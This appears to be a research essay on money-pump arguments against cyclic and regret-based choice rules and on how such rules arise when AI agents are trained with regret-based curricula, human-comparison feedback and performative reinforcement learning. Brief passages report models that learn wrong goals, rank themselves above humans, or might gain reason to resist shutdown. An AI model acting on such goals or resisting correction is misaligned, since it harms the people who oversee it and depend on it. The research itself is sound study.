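The dean's version of the pump fails if the agent looks ahead. Suppose the regret-averse agent knows that the trader will make exactly three offers. It knows that it would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave it with A less 3. It prefers B less 1, so it will decline the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between A and B less 1, and the agent accepts it. It has paid 1 for a gamble it prefers, which is not a sure loss.

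The trader can get around this by repeating any offer the agent declines, up to three offers in total. An agent who declines the first offer could then make only two swaps and would end up with C less 2. It prefers A less 3, so it makes all three swaps. But the agent reasons this way only if it trusts itself to choose rationally even after irrationally declining an offer, and it is unclear why it should.

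*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a series of offers that avoids this problem. The agent again starts with A.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines | Score for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | It pays 1 and keeps A, and the offers end | It will end up with C | 119 |
| Second | It swaps A for C, and the offers end | It will end up with B | 200 |
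| Third | It swaps A for B | It keeps A | 200 |

The agent works backwards from the bottom row. It would take B at the third offer, so it would take C at the second, and it therefore pays 1 at the first. It could have kept A for free by declining all three offers. The trader takes no risk, because the agent pays before any swap.

This argument only requires the agent to trust its own rationality for as long as it has made no mistakes. If it could reach the third offer without a mistake, it would take B there. But then declining C at the second offer was already a mistake, which is a contradiction. Similar reasoning shows that declining the first offer is a mistake.

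The trader can raise the price by adding offers at the beginning. The agent prefers B less 2 to A less 1, C less 3 to B less 2, and A less 4 to C less 3, so adding three offers raises the price from 1 to 4. With thirty added offers instead of three, the agent pays 31 at once to keep a gamble that never pays more than 30. Gustafsson describes a version in which the agent pays over $1 million.

A more cautious agent might refuse any step that could lead to an outcome it would never choose from the whole set. Since it would never choose A less 1 when A was available, it would decline the first offer. Gustafsson calls this policy self-regulation and argues that it fails because, given the agent's preferences, declining is still a mistake. He also constructs a series of offers with chance events in which every outcome the agent can expect is one it would never choose from the whole set. The agent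 still pays in this case, because self-regulation doesn't help it choose between those outcomes.

### Sticking to a plan

The agent could also decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then stick to that decision. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes it as cooperation between an agent's present and future selves, and identifies its psychological feasibility as a fundamental problem.

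Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. If the agent still prefers B to A at the third offer, refusing B means acting against its preference. If making the plan changes its preferences, it escapes the pump only by giving up its cyclic preferences, which is what the argument is meant to show it should do. If the plan makes it unable to accept later offers, the agent has a way to bind itself that the original problem didn't include, and we can change the problem so that this option isn't worth taking. If it simply likes keeping to plans, it is unclear why an old plan should matter once the reasons for making it are gone.

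The objection to acting against one's preference is less decisive than Gustafsson suggests. The second premise is just the claim that an agent's preference at the moment of choice settles what it should do, which someone who believes in resolute choice denies. An agent who can stick to a plan keeps A without paying, and even the agent who pays would prefer that. But while resolve can rule out paying for A, it doesn't help the agent choose a plan in the first place, because for each of A, B and C, the agent still prefers one of the other two.

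### Ties instead of cycles

Preferences can also violate transitivity without forming a strict cycle. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two lumps and three, and so is indifferent in both cases. But they can tell three lumps from one, and prefer three.

Small charges can turn this into a strict cycle. Suppose one lump is free, two cost a cent and three cost two cents. If any difference in price breaks a tie, the drinker prefers one lump to two, and two lumps to three. But three lumps are still worth the extra two cents to them, so they prefer three to one. A trader can now use the same series of offers as before.

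The assumption that any cost breaks a tie is a weak form of transitivity, and not everyone will accept it. Someone might be unable to choose between free trips to Austin and Boston, even if the trip to Boston then cost a dollar. Gustafsson argues that such a person is vulnerable to a more complicated money pump, but he also has an argument that doesn't need the assumption. Suppose chance determines how many lumps the drinker gets.

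| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Second | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Third | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

The first gamble is better than the second in event 1, and the drinker is indifferent between them in the other two events, so by dominance the drinker should prefer the first. For the same reason, the drinker should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first, which is a strict cycle. Anyone who accepts dominance therefore can't defend intransitive indifference by saying that it is too mild to exploit.

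### Regret over the whole menu

Gustafsson's series of offers relies on the assumption that the agent's preference between A less 1 and C depends only on those two gambles, which isn't true of an agent with menu-dependent preferences. Loomes and Sugden relied on regret over the whole menu to argue that regret theory doesn't lead to endless trading or bankruptcy.

In Quiggin's version of the theory, for example, the agent minimises its average squared shortfall from the best payoff in each state. When A, B and C are all available, the squared shortfalls of each add up to 500, while those of A less 1 add up to 563. An agent who compares each gamble with everything it could still get therefore declines the first offer. It may later swap A for B or C, but it never pays.

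However, a trader can exploit the menu dependence itself. Take the minimax regret agent and its three options from earlier, where A pays 10, 10 and 0, B pays 4, 14 and 4, and C pays 8, 9 and 8. The agent holds C. The trader gives it three choices: pay 0.5 to keep C for good, swap C for A, or wait. If the agent waits, the trader withdraws A and offers to swap C for B.

The agent knows that it would accept B, because it prefers B to C when A isn't available. But while A is available, paying 0.5 to keep C has a largest shortfall of 5.5, compared with 6 for B and 8 for A. The agent therefore pays, although it could have kept C for free by waiting and then refusing B.

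The trick also works on an agent who follows Quiggin's rule and holds A. The trader briefly offers a gamble that pays 55 in state 1 and nothing otherwise, and will later offer to swap A for B. While the first offer is open, the squared shortfalls total 1,325 for B, 1,300 for the new gamble and 1,118 for A minus 1, so the agent pays 1 to keep A, which is a sure loss, though far from bankruptcy.

Both agents could avoid paying if they kept counting options that are no longer available. If the minimax regret agent still measured its shortfalls against A, it would refuse B and keep C for free. But this breaks the second premise, and Gustafsson would say that the agent is worrying about a sunk cost. It is also unclear how far back the agent should count lost options, since almost everyone has at some point turned down an option that would change how their remaining options compare if it still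 counted.

### Choices that are comparative by nature

In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that money pumps don't work when the value of an option depends on what the agent rejects. Their best example is a bet on a race between two runners. Suppose A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent of the time, and C beats A 65 per cent of the time. A sensible gambler bets on A against B, on B against C, and on C against A.

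If the gambler has bet on A against B, nobody can sell them a switch to C, because C isn't running in that race. They might pay to bet on C in its race against A instead, which would raise their chance of winning from 55 to 65 per cent. But they wouldn't pay to switch again, because neither of the other races offers a better chance.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit make the same claim about regret. Someone might be happier to gain $800 on shares they bought yesterday than $900 on a portfolio they haven't touched for months. They might also prefer the $900 to gaining $1,000 on their remaining shares the day after selling half of them. But they might prefer the $1,000 to the $800, because the extra $200 makes up for the regret.

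The defence works for the runners because the gambler is really choosing between three races, and their chances of winning rank those races transitively. It is less convincing for the regret-averse agent, because the trader can hand over A, B and C as often as it likes. A defender could say that A is worth more to the agent once it has turned down C, and that this makes up for the 3 it paid on the first circuit. But that extra value can't also make up for the 3 it pays on the second, which only returns it to holding A after just turning down C.

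Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept that cycles have other disadvantages. Whoever decides the order of the comparisons can often decide the result, and people who learn to care less about regret may end up materially better off.

They also defend some cycles as an acceptable result of using a convenient rule of thumb. For example, an employer might hire the more intelligent of two candidates, unless their IQ scores are within three points, in which case the employer hires the more experienced one. The employer then prefers a candidate with an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience to one with 117 and three years, and prefers the second candidate to one with 120 and no experience. But the employer also prefers the third candidate to the first. Using the rule is reasonable if the effort it saves outweighs the harm from its occasional cycles, but it doesn't give the employer a coherent ranking of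 the candidates.

In *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, Butler and Blavatskyy (2019) go further and conclude that cyclic choices can be justified. They compare cycles like the one among the steel bars to the paradox of majority voting. Their conclusion seems right for someone paid for picking the winner, as with the runners. But someone who receives the gamble's payoff could lose 27 in a single circuit of A, B and C, and the analogy with voting doesn't explain why that would be acceptable.

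### Counting regret as part of the outcome

We can also remove the cycle by including regret in the description of each outcome. "B when A was available" and "B when C was available" are then different outcomes, so the agent's preferences no longer form a cycle over the same three things. This is the polite guest's defence again, and it needs a limit on how freely we may redescribe outcomes.

Gustafsson's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. Suppose someone would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But given a choice between staying at home and going mountaineering, they would go mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. It can be rational to care about being a coward, so staying at home instead of going mountaineering is a different outcome from staying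 at home instead of visiting Rome. The preferences therefore don't form a cycle.

Regret could pass this test when it is a feeling. If someone will spend a miserable evening thinking about the 30 they missed, they have as much reason to avoid that as to avoid a headache. But many agents will never learn what they missed, and some will learn but not mind. For them, the only thing left to add to the outcome is the fact that another option was available. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about that fact for its own sake.

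The test keeps transitivity from becoming an empty requirement, but we can apply it only after deciding what is worth caring about. Gustafsson acknowledges that this judgment goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality. Relying on it also means accepting much of Sen's point about the chooser's aims and values.

### Whether each swap is new evidence

When an agent's choice is evidence about the state, a trader's ability to impose a sure loss depends on whether the agent's later swaps are evidence too. Gallow's example against benchmark theory has three boxes. The first holds $150 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would choose the second, the second holds $100 if the predicted choice was the third, and the third holds $50 if it was the first. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time. In pairwise choices, benchmark theory and Barnett's graded ratifiability both favour the first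 box over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

Suppose the predictor forecast only which box the agent would pick at the start, and the agent picked the first box. Later swaps would then provide no evidence about the boxes' contents, so the probabilities stay fixed. The first box is worth 0.1 × 150 = $15, the second 0.1 × 100 = $10 and the third 0.8 × 50 = $40. The agent pays $5 to swap to the third box and then refuses to swap again. With fixed probabilities, both rules agree with expected utility, so the cycle disappears.

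Now suppose the predictor forecast which box the agent would finally keep. If the agent treats each swap as its last, each swap changes its beliefs about the contents. Once it has the third box, it expects $100 in the second, and once it has the second, it expects $150 in the first. After three swaps at $5 each, it has the first box again and $15 less. This is a sure loss because the predictor filled the boxes before the trading began.

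Foresight doesn't solve the problem. The trader can ask for $5 to leave the agent with the first box. If the agent declines, the trader offers to swap the first box for the second and, if the agent refuses that, for the third. The agent knows that if it refused the second box it would accept the third, which it prefers to the first. Since it prefers the second box to the third, it would accept the second. It would rather keep the first box and lose $5 than end up with the second, so it pays.

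A trader therefore needs a predictor that forecasts the result of the trading, not just the first choice, to exploit these agents through their cycles. Most traders would struggle to get one. But avoiding cycles would not make the agents safe from exploitation, since Oesterheld and Conitzer's two-box seller needs no cycle to make money from agents that follow the same rules.

### Rule by rule

The table compares the main rules. The rows for rules that treat the agent's choice as evidence assume that the conditional probabilities stay the same when the menu changes.

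| Rule | Cycle within one menu | Cycle across pairs | Menu dependence | Sure losses from trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent stops counting options once they have gone |
| Regret theory, 1982 version | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, even with foresight, unless the agent can stick to a plan |
| Regret theory, Quiggin's version | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same assumption as minimax regret |
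| Ratifiability | No ranking, and sometimes no option passes | Yes | Only if the agent picks the best of the options that pass | Yes, if each swap is new evidence |
| Benchmark theory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if each swap is new evidence |
| Graded ratifiability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if each swap is new evidence |
| Tournament rules | Yes, but they still select winners | Yes | Yes, in which options they permit | Yes, if each swap is new evidence |
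| Evidential decision theory | No | No | No | Not from swaps, but the agent may pay to avoid information |

Tournament rules can also permit a loss in a single choice, without a series of trades. Suppose A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, and the agent can also choose A less a fee of 1. If the fee is small enough, A less 1 still beats C. A beats A less 1, so the four options form a cycle, and all of them are in the top cycle. The agent may therefore pay 1 for A when it could have A for free. Gustafsson notes this about a similar rule and instead uses the uncovered set, which excludes A less 1 because A beats it and everything it beats.

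Evidential decision theory avoids the swaps because it gives each of Gallow's boxes a single value, $15 for the first, $10 for the second and $5 for the third. An agent who follows it would keep the first box and refuse every offer. But that agent would still pay to keep the orphan quiet, so avoiding cyclic preferences does not prevent an agent from paying for something it would be better off without.

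## What this means for the goals given to AI agents

Developers rarely write down an AI agent's goals in full. They usually train the agent on a score, and some scores are comparative, such as how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done or which of two answers people chose. An agent that learns by trial and error can also end up passing the ratifiability test. Training can therefore produce preference cycles and menu dependence whatever decision rule the developers had in mind.

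### Training on the levels where the agent falls shortest

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Developers usually train it to maximise its average reward on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution, so rare levels have little influence on what it learns.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can teach an agent the wrong goal. A mouse in a maze gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that runs to the corner and ignores the cheese earns almost as much as one that looks for it. If the cheese is later somewhere else, the mouse that learned to run to the corner will run skilfully to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

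In 2020, Dennis and colleagues introduced an alternative called unsupervised environment design. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels on which the agent's regret is largest, and the agent trains on those. This is minimax regret, with policies as the options and levels as the states. An adversary that minimised the agent's reward could choose a maze in which the mouse can't reach the cheese, which would teach the agent nothing. Regret is zero in such a maze, because no policy could do better.

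To see why this helps, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in one level in a thousand. Ignoring the cheese lowers the mouse's average reward by at most 0.001, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may leave it with the wrong goal. An adversary would pick only the levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse could fall short of the best possible reward by as much as 1.

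Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimax regret training avoids the problem in theory. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is best on every level and so has zero regret. A policy whose largest regret is within 0.01 of the minimum is therefore within 0.01 of the best on every level, even if some levels later become more or less common. The proof assumes that the adversary can find the rare levels and that the reward is correct on them.

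Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments in three kinds of maze. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the true goal from the false one, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents on levels that nearly all distinguished the two. Agents trained on random levels needed a share of about 10 per cent to learn the true goal in two of the mazes and 1 per cent in the third. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent, and some succeeded at lower shares. Agents trained with the best adversary, which could edit levels and had access to the highest possible reward on each, learned the true goal at every share above zero.

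The regret-based methods did worst in a maze where the mouse collects keys and spends them on opening chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful, but the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. When the highest possible reward on a level isn't available, the adversary has to estimate it, and here it used the highest reward the agent had earned on that level. The agent rarely earns a high reward by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low and the adversary calculated low regret on levels where the true regret was high. With this estimate, the level-editing adversary did worse than random training.

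Two later papers, *TRACED* (2025) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), therefore look for better approximations of regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead chooses levels by "learnability", which favours levels the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. This measure needs no benchmark, but it could miss the levels that matter most for goal misgeneralisation. If the mouse never reaches the cheese on some level, that level's learnability is zero, although the mouse's regret there is as large as it can be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew of no study that had tested learnability against this problem.

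For a fixed set of policies and levels, each policy has one largest regret, so this kind of training can't produce a cycle. But the ranking can change when the set grows, just as adding A made the minimax regret agent switch from B to C. Finding a new policy that does very well on one level can reverse the order of two existing policies, even if nobody ever uses the new one.

The same reversal can happen during training if the benchmark is the highest reward so far, because one lucky run can raise it. The reversal matters less when one policy is at least as good as every possible rival on every level, since that policy has no shortfall and comes first in any set that includes it. Such a policy may not exist if the agent can't tell which level it is in, or if its network is too small to do well on all of them.

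### Learning a goal from people's comparisons

To train a chatbot, developers often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns these choices into a reward. As *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the standard version assumes that each answer y has a score r(y), and that

probability that a person prefers y to z = σ(r(y) − r(z))

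where σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero. The answer with the higher score therefore wins more than half the time, so no set of scores can represent a cycle.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose 20 per cent of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 40 per cent rank them C, A, B. Then 60 per cent prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 80 per cent prefer C to A.

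If the developers collect equal numbers of each comparison, the fitted scores will rank the answers by their average share of wins, which is 60 per cent for C, 50 for B and 40 for A. A chatbot that maximises this reward gives answer C, although most people prefer B to C. If the developers had left A out, B would have scored higher than C. The single score removes the cycle but not the menu dependence, because the ranking of B and C depends on which other answers the developers chose to compare.

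Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people's comparisons reflect regret. On this model, someone who compares two short clips of behaviour judges how far each falls short of the best behaviour, and doesn't just add up the rewards in the clip. Suppose a robot loses a point for every step it takes before leaving a maze. One clip shows it taking three steps towards the exit and the other shows three steps into a dead end. Both clips earn −3, but most people would prefer the first. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is:

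best possible reward from its first position − (reward during the clip + best possible reward from its last position)

If both clips start 10 steps from the exit, the first ends 7 steps away and has a regret of −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0. The second ends 13 steps away and has a regret of −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6.

This score is comparative, but it can't produce a cycle because each clip's benchmark is the best possible reward from its own starting position. That benchmark doesn't depend on the other clip, so each clip has the same regret in every comparison. The model therefore can't represent the cycle among answers A, B and C.

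Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, does allow cycles. Its preference model takes two answers as input and predicts how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the next step as a game in which two players each try to give the answer people prefer. The chatbot learns a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent.

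This is the kind of lottery that Fishburn recommended for agents with cyclic preferences. In the example, the policy gives B 60 per cent of the time and A and C 20 per cent each. Against an opponent who always gives A, it wins 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 50 per cent of the time, and it does equally well against B and C. A chatbot that always gave C would lose more often than not to one that always gave B.

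As *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* notes, the equilibrium must involve randomising when no answer wins a majority against the others. The difficulty of sticking to a lottery's result matters less for a chatbot, because a user unhappy with the answer can only ask for another draw. But the policy still depends on which answers are available, since it would always give B if A were removed.

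Several groups have since developed the idea. Most algorithms penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, which shifts the equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that one algorithm, which doesn't use this penalty, reaches an equilibrium of the original game, provided that some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to more than two players, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which are mostly used to generate images. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps the cycles, by representing people's preferences as a weighted network of comparisons. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims instead for a policy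 that reflects different groups in proportion to their size.

### When the environment reacts to the agent's policy

Most reinforcement learning assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions but not to its policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. In early trials, careful driving may work well because other drivers don't know which cars are careful. Once self-driving cars are common and known to avoid risks, other drivers cut in front of them, and careful driving becomes much slower.

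Bell and colleagues study agents that estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that no other action would earn more while the agent follows it. If one did, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the agent would move away from the policy.

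The agent may therefore be unable to learn the best policy. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor can read the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, and taking both boxes always adds 5. The average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But for any p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the agent can settle only on taking both, which earns 5.

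A causal decision theorist who could choose a policy before the prediction would take one box here, because the policy affects what the predictor does. The agent goes wrong because it learns the value of each action while treating its own policy as fixed.

If the environment responds smoothly to the policy, there is at least one ratifiable policy, but the agent may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city with probability one half. An agent that takes whichever action looks best, apart from occasional exploration, never gives the two cities equal probability, so it never settles on a policy.

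Bell and colleagues also describe a game in which learning seems to cycle. The agent plays rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that chooses with the same probabilities as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. An agent that always plays rock always draws, but it learns that paper would beat rock. After switching to paper, it learns that scissors would win. In simulations, the agents kept switching, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues suspect that the agents never settle, but have not proved it. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which loses 3 per game on average and is the worst possible policy.

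One way to avoid these failures is to score whole policies instead of actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that considers a set of models of its environment and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. In a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1, it takes one box whenever the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, which is the best policy. But the agent is given the prizes and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn. Its success probably comes from scoring policies rather than from the worst-case rule, since an ordinary expected-reward calculation over the same policies would give the same answer.

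Research on "performative" reinforcement learning studies the same problem in different terms. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces, which is close to ratifiability. Chen and Huang (2025) point out in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that a stable policy can fall well short of the best one, as taking both boxes does above. Their method estimates how the reward changes when the policy and the environment change together. They prove that it finds the best policy if the environment responds smoothly and a bonus for randomising is large enough to outweigh that response.

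An agent may have no stable policy unless it randomises, and sometimes randomising isn't enough. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that draws a policy from a mixture at the start of each episode. Some mixture always meets a weak form of stability, roughly that no small change to the policies would help. But Mandal gives a case in which every mixture fails a stronger form, because some quite different policy would do better in the environments that the mixture produces. In the corresponding prediction problem, a stable mixture always exists. The possibility that none exists makes ratifiability a less reliable target for agents that make long series of choices.

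Agents can also learn to treat their own choices as evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Suppose two copies of such an agent each decide whether to cooperate. Each would do better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice has reason to cooperate, as evidential decision theory recommends. How an agent learns can therefore affect whether it follows evidential decision theory or ends up with ratifiable policies, even if its rewards are the same.

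An agent's behaviour can also depend on how its overseer reasons. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected value of the agent's action. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory, and Oesterheld shows that either theory may describe how the agent behaves, depending on the situation. Developers who choose only the agent's decision theory may therefore get behaviour they did not expect.

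### Whether language models' choices run in cycles

Researchers have begun to test language models for cycles, much as economists tested people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if every answer were decided by a coin toss.

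Newer models also look consistent on this kind of test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to the choices of each of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. But the study reports a gap between the models' stated preferences and their behaviour.

Random triples are a fairly easy test, because many of them contain outcomes that differ greatly in appeal. Wasson, Song and colleagues used a harder test in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven moral principles and six levels of severity. They presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices.

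| Pattern of choices | Sets that fit |
|---|---|
| One ranking, which the model follows at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, which the model follows at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of several consistent rankings | 13 of 60 |

The 40 per cent failure rate on the first test is compatible with only 1 per cent of triples forming cycles, because seven principles form 35 triples and a single cycle makes the whole set fail. If each triple had an independent 1 per cent chance of forming a cycle, about 30 per cent of sets would fail. If the choices were random, only about one set in 400 would pass.

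More worryingly, swapping the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or which triples formed cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models appeared to have consistent rankings, which were nearly identical across models. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets of choices. Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers across orders, so averaging may account for some of the consistency they found. But Wasson and colleagues recorded each model's first word without letting it reason, and models that reason first may choose differently.

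*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found real cycles in the preferences of seven smaller models whose weights are public. When asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The models' choices remained inconsistent when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order fixed.

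Their explanation is that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent on its own, so its choices can form a cycle just as a divided electorate's can. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

However, a mixture of rankings doesn't have to mean a mixture of values. When Qwen 2.5 14B judged which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, the best description of its choices used about 4.5 rankings, although only one ranking is correct. The extra rankings presumably came from confusion or guessing. Mixtures also fitted only 13 of the 60 sets in Wasson and colleagues' test, so they can't explain every inconsistency.

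None of these tests shows whether a model uses a comparative rule. A test that did would need gambles that list the payoff in each state, like those in the experiments on regret theory, or menus of more than two options. The consistency tests proposed in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) include one for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it could detect some kinds of menu dependence.

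### Whether capable agents must be coherent

Some AI safety researchers expect capable agents to have coherent preferences, because they think an agent without them would waste resources or lose money to traders. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the theorems people cite for this view don't support it. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, including completeness and transitivity. The theorem doesn't show whether an agent that violates the axioms will lose anything.

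A money-pump argument could fill that gap, and Gustafsson offers one for completeness as well as transitivity. Thornley answers that an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. The person who can't choose between trips to Austin and Boston, even if one costs a dollar more, could swap Austin for Boston but would then refuse to pay a dollar to swap back. Refusing doesn't go against their preferences, because they don't prefer the Austin trip at the extra dollar to the Boston trip they have.

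An agent with cyclic preferences could follow the same policy, but would sometimes have to act against its preferences. After two paid swaps, the regret-averse agent would have to refuse A less 3, which it prefers to C less 2. Thornley's argument is therefore a better defence of incomplete preferences than of the cycles that comparative rules produce.

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in 2023 that an agent with incomplete preferences is like a committee whose members each have a veto. The members could often all expect to do better by agreeing in advance to give way on some decisions in return for others, and such agreements would move the agent towards complete preferences. This matters because Thornley has proposed training agents to have incomplete preferences so that they have no reason to resist being shut down. If capable agents tend to complete their preferences, they might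 come to have such a reason.

Agents could also become coherent for reasons unrelated to exploitation. *Value systematization* argues that an agent may learn to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, and that this is the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire dangerous goals. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have fewer preference cycles, which fits this account but also fits the simpler explanation that larger models make fewer mistakes.

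Consistent preferences can still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which models with fairly consistent rankings valued themselves above humans. Removing any remaining cycles from such a model's preferences would make its goals easier to measure without making them safer.

### Choosing the benchmark

Developers who want to score an agent by its shortfalls can avoid cycles if they fix the benchmark in advance. In the three-option example that produced a cycle under minimax regret, the best payoffs on the full menu were 10, 14 and 8. If the agent measures shortfalls from those figures on every menu, it always ranks C first and A last, even when a decoy is added.

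The developers still have to choose the benchmark well. In the maze with keys and chests, the estimated benchmark failed because it depended on what the agent had already achieved. Where possible, a benchmark should come from a separate calculation of the best result or from a fixed reference policy. Developers who have reasonable probabilities for the states can avoid the problem by averaging over them, since any benchmark common to all the options then cancels out.

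The same issue arises when one language model judges the answers of others. Chawla and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues in which the judge's preferences were not transitive, so the ranking of models depended on which baseline model they were compared with. Using one baseline gives each model a single score, but the ranking may still depend on the baseline chosen. Researchers can test for this by repeating the comparison with several baselines.

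When the agent's choice is evidence about the state, fixing the benchmark still prevents cycles, provided that the conditional probabilities stay the same, but the benchmark can also determine which option the agent takes. In Newcomb's problem, benchmark theory takes both boxes if the benchmark is the average of the two options, but only one if it is zero in every state. If the environment reacts to the policy itself, as it does to the careful car, developers should score whole policies, because an agent that scores actions may be unable to learn the best policy.

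Tests of trained agents should include menus of three or more options, since choices between two options can't reveal a decoy effect. Researchers should also vary the order of the options and check each set of choices for cycles before averaging, because averaging made four of Wasson and colleagues' five models look consistent when they weren't, or much more consistent than they were.
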